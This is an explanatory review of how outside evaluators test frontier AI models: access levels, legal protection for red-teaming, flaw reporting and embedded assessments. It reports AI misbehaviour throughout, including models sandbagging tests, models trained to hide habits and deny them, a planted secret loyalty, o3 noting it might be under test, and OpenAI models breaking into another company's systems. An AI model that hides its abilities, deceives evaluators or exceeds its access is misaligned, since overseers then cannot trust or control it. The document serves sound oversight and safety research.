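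Fine-tuning was much better at measuring a model's ability than at showing whether the model had been hiding it. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be may not have to settle that question. The experiment was small, and a weakness installed with a password may be easier to remove than one that arose another way.

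### White-box access

White-box access adds the model's *gradients*, which show how the output would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. An evaluator can use gradients to calculate an attack instead of guessing at one, and the result is often a string of gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Attacks calculated on open-weight models have also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so outsiders can get some of this benefit without the developer's help.

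White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which black-box testing does poorly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a user has told the model they are conservative or liberal, but no classifier can tell which from the model's activations, the model probably isn't using that information. This inference depends on how good the classifier is, and methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

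In practice, the tools for looking inside a model have worked less well than this suggests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained it further not to admit the habit. An AI agent then investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses about its habit, succeeding if any was right.

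| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool was a black-box one, though it needed more access than a chat window provides. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. The attempt to make models honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on these false leads. In other cases, a tool produced evidence of the hidden habit, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion.

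O'Neil could fairly cite these results, but they have limits. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. Each habit was also planted deliberately, and may leave different traces from a fault that develops by itself. The experiment suggests that evaluators need good tools and practice to benefit from deeper access, but it gives no reason to refuse that access, since an evaluator with white-box access can also use every black-box tool.

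### Documents, data and time

Some problems are much easier to find in a developer's files than in its model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe an experiment in which inspecting the training data revealed a planted loyalty that black-box audits missed.

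Documents also save time. A developer can take weeks or months to find the right settings for fine-tuning a large model, and an evaluator who has them need not repeat the search. Internal test results show what the developer has already tested, and full transcripts may show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test. Evaluators sometimes get much less. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement was better than nothing, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

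According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

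Time, information and access can partly make up for one another. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer tries per test, which helps when time is short. But a team with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and even complete documents may not reveal a hidden trigger that would show up in the model's internals.

### The three proposed access levels

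The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3, which specify what access to the model, information about it and time an evaluator gets. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box use before release, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, full reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' verdicts | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
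| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the developer's standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, a description of safeguards | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and data connections | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, data used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
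| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives more access than many evaluators have had. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could offer AL2 now, since companies have provided most of its parts before. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They match the three levels to three standards in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), but this is their interpretation, and the text allows others.

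The labels are already being defined in different ways. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three names but places the model's full reasoning at AL2. Readers of a report that mentions only "AL1 access" therefore can't tell whether the evaluator saw the reasoning.

### What could leak, and how to prevent it

Evaluators can do white-box work without a copy of the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box* access, they send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results. They could also develop a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices, as in an embedded assessment.

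Even when the weights stay on the developer's servers, the results an evaluator receives can reveal more about the model than they seem to. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and some combinations of weights and activations might make it possible to reconstruct the weights. A small sample of the weights, however, would probably be of little use to an attacker. A simple ban on sharing weights would therefore block some low-risk requests and allow some risky ones. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

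Hurel and colleagues give the fullest treatment of these risks in a paper that RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published in May 2026 with support from Google. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. They identify seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of the developer's methods, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They also consider *weaponisation*, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. In an "Access–Risk Matrix", they rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk.

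| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Jailbreaks | An attacker learns which refusals are weak |
| Internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure | Someone copies the weights |
| Internals, with power to change them | Tampering, jailbreaks, weaponisation, continuing access | Someone removes the safeguards or plants a hidden trigger |
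| Training data | Reconstruction of methods, accidental exposure | A competitor learns how the developer prepares its data |
| Internal test results | Accidental exposure | A list of known weaknesses gets out |
| Tools connected to the model | Continuing access | A hidden entry point stays open after the test |
| The developer's servers | Stolen credentials, continuing access | An intruder is hard to detect and remove |

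Black-box access also carries risks. Someone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them, a risk the paper rates as medium. Its ratings are expert judgements, which it calls indicative, and many of its examples come from outside the evaluation of models. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 without adequate restrictions. The complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This case is more relevant to handing out copies of a model than to providing access through a controlled interface.

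The proposed safeguards are technical, procedural and contractual. The developer is responsible for the technical safeguards, which include protected hardware that prevents anyone from exporting the weights, isolated environments for fine-tuning, physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically. Procedural safeguards include vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and agreeing in advance how to report a dangerous finding. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and notify the developer of breaches, and can protect evaluators from liability for good-faith research.

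Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, but their table of safeguards has no entry for tampering. They recommend isolated fine-tuning as a safeguard against jailbreaks, and it would also help against tampering, especially if the evaluator works on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards.

Some of the safeguards could weaken the evaluation. The paper recommends that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which might expose an attempt to copy the model but would also show the developer what the evaluator is testing. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators could guard against this by withholding some questions until the developer has finalized the release version.

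## Testing without permission: terms of service, liability and flaw reports

An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a closed model or read its activations needs the developer's agreement, but anyone can open an account and question the public version. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot tells people with chest pain to see a doctor, and whether it still does so when a user keeps insisting that the pain is nothing. The test needs a few thousand conversations, and the researcher intends to publish the results. The work can stop at several points before then.

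### Accepting the terms

To open an account, a researcher must accept the company's *terms of service*, a contract that lists forbidden uses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what red teams do, such as getting past a model's safeguards. Companies write these rules to deter misuse, but the rules also apply to researchers who ask for a forbidden answer only to find out whether the model will give it. The terms allowed companies to sue, and to close an account without giving a reason.

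Some terms seemed designed to discourage research into copyright. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if their infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended people's right to use the model if they used its output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

Asking a question about chest pain breaks none of these rules, but running thousands of automated conversations with invented patients might. The researcher could ask for permission through a *researcher access programme*, in which a company approves projects and sometimes pays for them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that applicants without contacts at the company often heard nothing back. They base this on informal conversations with colleagues who do this kind of work, and acknowledge that it leaves out people who had given up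 or never started.

Evaluators who join a company's programme also give up some control over their work. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network, commissions the work and decides who does it, and some members work only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A separate OpenAI programme takes applications for work on safety and misuse.

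### Running the test on the real product

Companies limit how quickly an account can send messages and use software to check whether a program is sending them. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, met these obstacles when they tried to test whether health chatbots answer different people differently. They invented users who differed in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into multi-turn conversations.

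They could have avoided some of the obstacles by using an API, but it may behave differently from a chatbot even when both use the same model. The chatbot may remember earlier conversations, take account of the user's location, or pass messages through filters that the API lacks. If a patient told the chatbot last month that she distrusts doctors, this could change what it says about her chest pain today. An API test that starts each conversation without that history would miss the effect.

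The companies do not disclose which facts about a user influence the chatbot's answers, and the researchers could not always reset an account. When two invented patients got different advice, the cause might have been their location, their history or chance. The model could also change without notice during the study, which would prevent anyone from repeating it.

Models gave steady answers to simple factual questions, and their *sycophancy*, the habit of siding with the user, emerged only over longer conversations. Even then, somebody had to decide which differences in the answers mattered, because an accurate answer can still reassure a patient too much. Another language model could judge the answers quickly, but a model trained to be agreeable may rate agreeable answers highly.

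Gorijavolu and colleagues show how hard it would be for an outsider to find out whether a chatbot treats some patients worse than others. They do not establish that any product does, because they do not report how often the chatbots' answers varied. They want companies to state which kinds of user information can affect health answers, give every version a stable label, and let approved teams test the product as patients see it.

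### Losing the account

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most accounts. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check these cases. The case they describe is that of an artist who found that Midjourney's images reproduced other people's work. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Each suspension came without a refund, the losses ran to hundreds of dollars, and bans on email addresses and credit cards made it hard to start again. (The artist, Reid Southen, is also one of the paper's authors.)

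A suspension can disrupt far more than one project if a researcher uses the same account for the rest of their work. Some researchers wait to see which tests others can run without being punished, or choose milder tests than the risk warrants. In a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some worry about hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test.

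These fears probably influence which models get examined. In early 2024, most of this research was on Meta's models, which people could download and test without risking an account, or OpenAI's, which had many users and whose rules were often loosely enforced. A company that suspended testers more readily might have faced less criticism simply because fewer people tested its models.

### Lawsuits and prosecution

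Breaking the terms of service is usually a matter of contract, so the most likely legal threat is a letter from the company's lawyers or a civil suit. In the United States, a company might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. The Act allows both civil suits and criminal charges. It is unclear whether the law covers someone who only uses prompts to make a model misbehave.

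U.S. federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, under a 2022 policy set out in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The research must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoid harm to the public, and serve mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Breaking an access rule in a website's terms is not enough for a charge by itself. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any case under the law.

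The policy may not cover the chest-pain test because it applies to "security" research. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice has a serious flaw, but no intruder has got in and no data have leaked. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, had asked the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also has no effect on civil suits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. That gap matters in cases like the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking and tried to have the case dismissed.

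In some places, knowingly making a model produce certain material, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime even when the purpose is testing, and no company can exempt researchers from criminal law.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. If a model's software is copyrighted, jailbreaking the model or opening a new account after a ban might count as bypassing such a measure.

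The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2024 it considered one for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. Supporters said researchers have to get around account requirements, rate limits and the models' safeguards. Opponents included the bodies that license disc encryption, which feared that the exemption might extend to DVD players with AI features. They also argued that the real obstacle was contracts, over which the Office had no power.

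In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. She recommended refusing the exemption because the companies' control of their own platforms would still block the research even without section 1201. To support this, she quoted Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, who had written that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. She also found it unlikely that the researchers' methods violated section 1201.

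The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendations in full, according to the Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, a lawyer at the Office, said the refusal to exempt AI security research was not a statement about the merits of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had taken a different view, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

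Researchers did not get the exemption, but the Register's view that ordinary jailbreaks fall outside section 1201 offers them some reassurance. If she is right, companies have one fewer ground for suing them. However, she based this view on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree. She suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to try again at the next review if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their work.

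### A British defence for very few people

In the UK, researchers can face prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Security minister Dan Jarvis promised in December 2025 to add a legal defence for people who find and report weaknesses responsibly, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported. By May 2026, people briefed on the plans were describing a much smaller change, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

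The planned defence would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop when they found a weakness, before confirming it was real, and owners often ignore reports without such proof. The defence would apply only to British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the workforce. They would have to do the tests in person, and officials had not addressed whether tests run by an AI agent would count.

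The defence would probably not protect people who test language models, because questioning a chatbot has little in common with scanning servers for known weaknesses. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The reform is due in a National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. Industry representatives told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have less restrictive laws, and that this has not made it harder to prosecute criminals there. They were talking about security work in general, and those countries' laws may still leave it unclear whether testing a model's advice or bias is legal.

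### The safe harbour proposal

An invited evaluator can negotiate legal protection in a contract. For everyone else, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers publicly promise a legal and a technical safe harbour. Both would cover research into any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids, so they would protect work on hate speech and dangerous advice as well as on security holes.

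Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the person had acted in good faith.

The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer an appeal to anyone it suspends, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review, and would not restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests.

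In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover and would avoid disrupting them or harming users. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared this with what seven companies offered in early 2024.

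| Company | Researcher access programme | Safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for penalties | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partial |
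| Cohere | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |

No company had a complete safe harbour, and the partial ones mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even when the research criticised them. OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, though the limits remained unclear.

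### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a fraudster whose account is suspended could not gain protection just by claiming to have been doing research, because protection depends on what people did, which others can check afterwards against the published rules. A real tester can show that they reported the flaw promptly and that their tests harmed nobody, unlike someone who used a model to write scam emails and sent them. Misuse would carry the same legal risk as before. The present terms of service also deter careful researchers more than criminals, who ignore them.

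This answers the objection well for lawsuits, because courts always judge conduct afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who keeps asking about nerve agents. If the model gives a dangerous answer, a later finding of bad faith can't undo it. A patient misuser could even file a few minor flaw reports as cover.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour, and they suggest two ways to do it. In the first, universities or nonprofits would vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they granted. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. This approach could admit many people without letting the company veto each one. However, a company might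 accept only a handful of partners, and an independent artist might have nobody to vouch for them.

In the second, a company could suspend an account at once but would have to hear an appeal, preferably with independent reviewers. A wrongly suspended researcher would lose some time but could resume work after winning the appeal. This seems enough for most subjects, including the chest-pain test. Vetting in advance makes more sense for the few subjects on which a single answer could do great harm.

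Either way, whoever judges good faith needs standards. When organisations and researchers disagree, HackerOne's guidance, *Safe Harbor*, refers them to common best practices in security research. Those practices are well established for software, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found disagreement in AI even about whether to warn a company before publishing.

### The protection available now

In February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). In January 2026, HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it promises not to sue researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The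 safe harbor covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a hospital that adopts it could not protect someone who tests a chatbot the hospital rents from another company.

HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name any organisation that had adopted the new text. CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside research. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, which does not clearly cover testing for flaws such as bad advice about chest pain. The policy also barred researchers from revealing a vulnerability without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

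Neither company appears to have made both of the promises that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) still recommended that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbours. It would limit the protection to people who follow established best practice, and it warns against leaving nobody liable for harm.

### How software researchers report flaws

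Suppose the chest-pain researcher keeps the account and finds that the chatbot often gives way to a stubborn user. The researcher must then decide whom to tell, and when. Software security has an established procedure for this, called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the product's maker in private, the maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the finder publishes after an agreed period. Many companies also run a *bug bounty*, which pays people for the flaws they report.

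When one flaw affects several makers' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. Once the flaw is public, it usually gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a catalogue of known weaknesses in software. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 that exposed data on many web servers, is CVE-2014-0160. A hospital's technicians can use that number to look up the affected versions and check whether they run one. They can also use it to tell whether two differently worded warnings describe the same problem.

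People can report AI flaws in many places, but no routine process connects them. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. A sample of the twelve shows how much they differ.

| Where to report | What it accepts | Whose systems | Anonymous reports | Questions: required / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Its own | Yes | 5 / 9–20 |
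| Google | Vulnerabilities | Its own | No | 8–9 / 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | Its own | No | 4 / 7 |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | Its own | No | 6–9 / 12–15 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Any | Yes | 13 / 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | Any | No | 15 / 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Any | Yes | 7 / 19 |

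Most of these forms were built for security vulnerabilities or for incidents that have already caused harm. The chest-pain flaw is not a security vulnerability, and as far as the researcher knows it has not yet hurt anyone. The AI Incident Database would take the report, but filing it there would not by itself get it to the engineers who could fix the flaw. Many AI researchers in the consultation did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT.

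The forms also leave out facts that developers need. Most ask for the model's name and little else in a standard format, but a report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of several models, used through a website, an API or another company's product. Only Google and CERT ask whether the finder has already made the flaw public, which affects how urgent the report is.

### One flaw in several companies' models

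Because one jailbreak can work on several companies' models, the person who finds it may need to warn them all. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a conscientious finder has to fill in a different form for each company.

*FLARE-AI* describes a single form meant to replace this paperwork. The form accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This scope was informed by Longpre and others' earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material showing children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime.

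The other answers determine what the form asks next. Six questions are compulsory, and a thorough report can answer about thirty. The software then produces a file in a standard format that other programs can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in it. The finder can download the report and keep it private, or send it to chosen developers, coordinators and databases at the same time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to labels, so that Meta would receive every report marked "Llama 3.3".

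OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design of FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tested early versions on real flaws and helped remove confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster corrections. Sending one report to many organisations also increases the risk that a working jailbreak leaks before anyone has blocked it. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, which removes one target for attackers but doesn't prevent leaks from the recipients.

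### Reproducing and repairing a model's flaw

Flaws in language models are often harder to reproduce than ordinary software bugs because a model may answer the same message differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in fifty tries on average and the developer tries it twenty times, the chance that it never works is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The developer might reasonably conclude that the report was mistaken. A useful report therefore has to include the full conversation, the number of attempts and how many of them produced the flaw.

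The finder may also be unable to say exactly what failed. An entry in the CVE list can name the affected versions of a program, but a chatbot's users often cannot tell which version of the model they are talking to. The flaw may lie in the model, in the instructions the company adds to each conversation or in a filter, and these are hard to tell apart from outside. If the chatbot drew on the user's past conversations, the developer may need to see those too, which creates a privacy problem when the finder is a real patient.

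Flaws in a model are even harder to repair. A programmer can often trace a software bug to a few lines of code, correct them and test that the fix worked. But a model's tendency to give way to a stubborn user comes from billions of weights, and nobody can identify which ones are at fault. The developer can add a filter or an instruction within days, but a patient who words the complaint differently may get past it. Retraining may fix the flaw more thoroughly, but it costs more and can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

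The usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw doesn't suit language models well. In software, the finder can publish the details once most users have the fix. If a language model's developer has blocked only one wording of a jailbreak, publishing the method may help others find another wording that still works. But keeping it secret for longer leaves users and other companies unaware of the risk. The finder could first publish the general problem and the failure rate, and hold back the exact prompts.

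Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded will keep giving the same advice about chest pain even after a corrected version comes out.

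## Evaluation by invitation: contracts, on-site work and required audits

An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release, or to see how a company uses its models in-house, needs an invitation and a contract from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and rarely make the terms public. They can also influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

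Suppose a company's employees use AI agents to write software, and the company claims its monitoring catches 95% of cases where an agent breaks the rules. It invites three people from a nonprofit to spend four weeks checking the claim. Whether anyone should believe their report depends heavily on the contract.

### The contract, step by step

The two sides first agree on the *scope*, meaning what the evaluators will examine. If the contract names the claim and leaves the method to the evaluators, they can decide which agents to study and what counts as breaking a rule. If the company picks the test cases, it can stick to the ones its monitoring handles well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and to adjust the scope when problems emerge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may also mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for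 an endorsement of the whole system. (Her firm, Schellman, sells assessments of this kind.)

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The company should grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell the evaluators that reason. A clause that leaves extra access to the company's discretion can remove these protections. Under such a clause, the three evaluators might learn in the second week that one department's agents run on a separate system, ask to see it and get no answer.

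Confidentiality clauses protect trade secrets and people's private data. They may require evaluators to work on company laptops, take no copies away and let the company's lawyers review their notes. But evaluators need their own record to defend a finding that the company disputes, because if the company holds the only copy of the notes, it controls the evidence. The contract should also preserve the evaluators' right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities, because a strict promise of secrecy could discourage them from doing so.

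Evaluators need a safe harbour for tests within the agreed scope. If that scope is vague, it is unclear which tests are protected, and a cautious evaluator will avoid any that might fall outside it. Employees may choose their words carefully in interviews with outsiders, or move sensitive discussions to places where outsiders can't follow.

The company then reads a draft. A fixed period for the company to point out factual errors improves the report, provided the evaluators decide what to change and can publish any remaining disagreement. If the contract requires the company's approval, the company can block publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a report on the risks of their internal AI agents, and none required approval before METR published it.

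Redaction is harder to settle because some secrets are legitimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the broadest of these categories. If the evaluators found that the monitoring caught 60% of cases instead of 95%, the company could plausibly say that publishing the figure would drive away customers. Some contracts allow even more redaction. When METR and Redwood Research investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

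Evaluators can reduce the damage from redactions by telling readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR did not mark every omission, so readers have to trust its judgement about what was important.

Even a well-protected report may go unpublished if the contract has an *exit clause*, which lets the developer withdraw before publication and leaves the public with only the dates and purpose of the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think such clauses might attract reluctant companies, but they acknowledge the drawback. If ten companies host evaluations and the three with the worst results withdraw, the seven published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. When evaluators do publish, Innovation, Science and Economic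 Development Canada's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that they disclose enough for others to judge the evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

A contract can require the developer to state, after the evaluation, which recommendations it accepts, when it will act on them and why it rejects the others. It can also give the evaluators a right to return and check the repairs. Without that right, they may never learn whether the developer fixed anything, and the developer can put off another evaluation until it expects a good result.

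### Embedded assessments

The argument for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company, is that a test of the finished model leaves out too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, because these incidents arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's controls and procedures. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants employee-like access for itself, but the summer's incidents support it.

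Some problems are also visible only during training. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them. An evaluator who sees only the released version could then miss behaviour that was obvious midway through training.

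Working on site can also make deep access safer. A remote evaluator needs passwords and connections that an intruder might steal, whereas a visitor can use a company laptop in a locked room. The visitor also tests the company's live systems instead of a copy that may be out of date. But visitors overhear conversations and learn how the company's engineers solve problems, which laptop restrictions can't prevent. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated teams and making them wait before they join a competitor.

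They organise the design of an embedded assessment around seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's internal AI agents; limits on what those agents can reach and do; whether models behave as intended | At least these three areas |
| How do they gather evidence? | Testing systems, questioning staff, reading documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
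| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, plus special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
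| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the assessment, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government agency | The senior employee, then the board; a government agency if both fail, once the parties can agree on this |

The three kinds of evidence work best together. In the monitoring example, a document might support the 95% figure, an engineer might mention that the company had tried only easy cases, and a direct test could then measure how well the monitoring handles hard ones.

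The most demanding recommendation is to keep evaluators on site permanently. A visit of fixed length is easier to plan, but it may end just as evaluators find something interesting, and its findings go out of date when the company changes its systems. An open-ended visit avoids the first problem but needs a rule for when to stop. Permanent evaluators can investigate an incident on the day it happens and follow the repair until it is finished.

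They may also grow too friendly with the people they assess. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Colleagues who work elsewhere could review the evaluators' findings instead. The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Few organisations can do this work, and placing permanent teams in several companies would take people away from testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues accept flexible, periodic visits as a temporary substitute but don't consider them equivalent.

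Unannounced visits make it harder for a company to fix or hide problems before evaluators arrive. They are more useful for checking what staff say than for checking monitoring systems, because a company can coach its staff overnight but could hardly rebuild its monitoring in that time. An evaluator who arrives without warning may still have to wait for vetting, a laptop and an escort, which gives the company some time to prepare.

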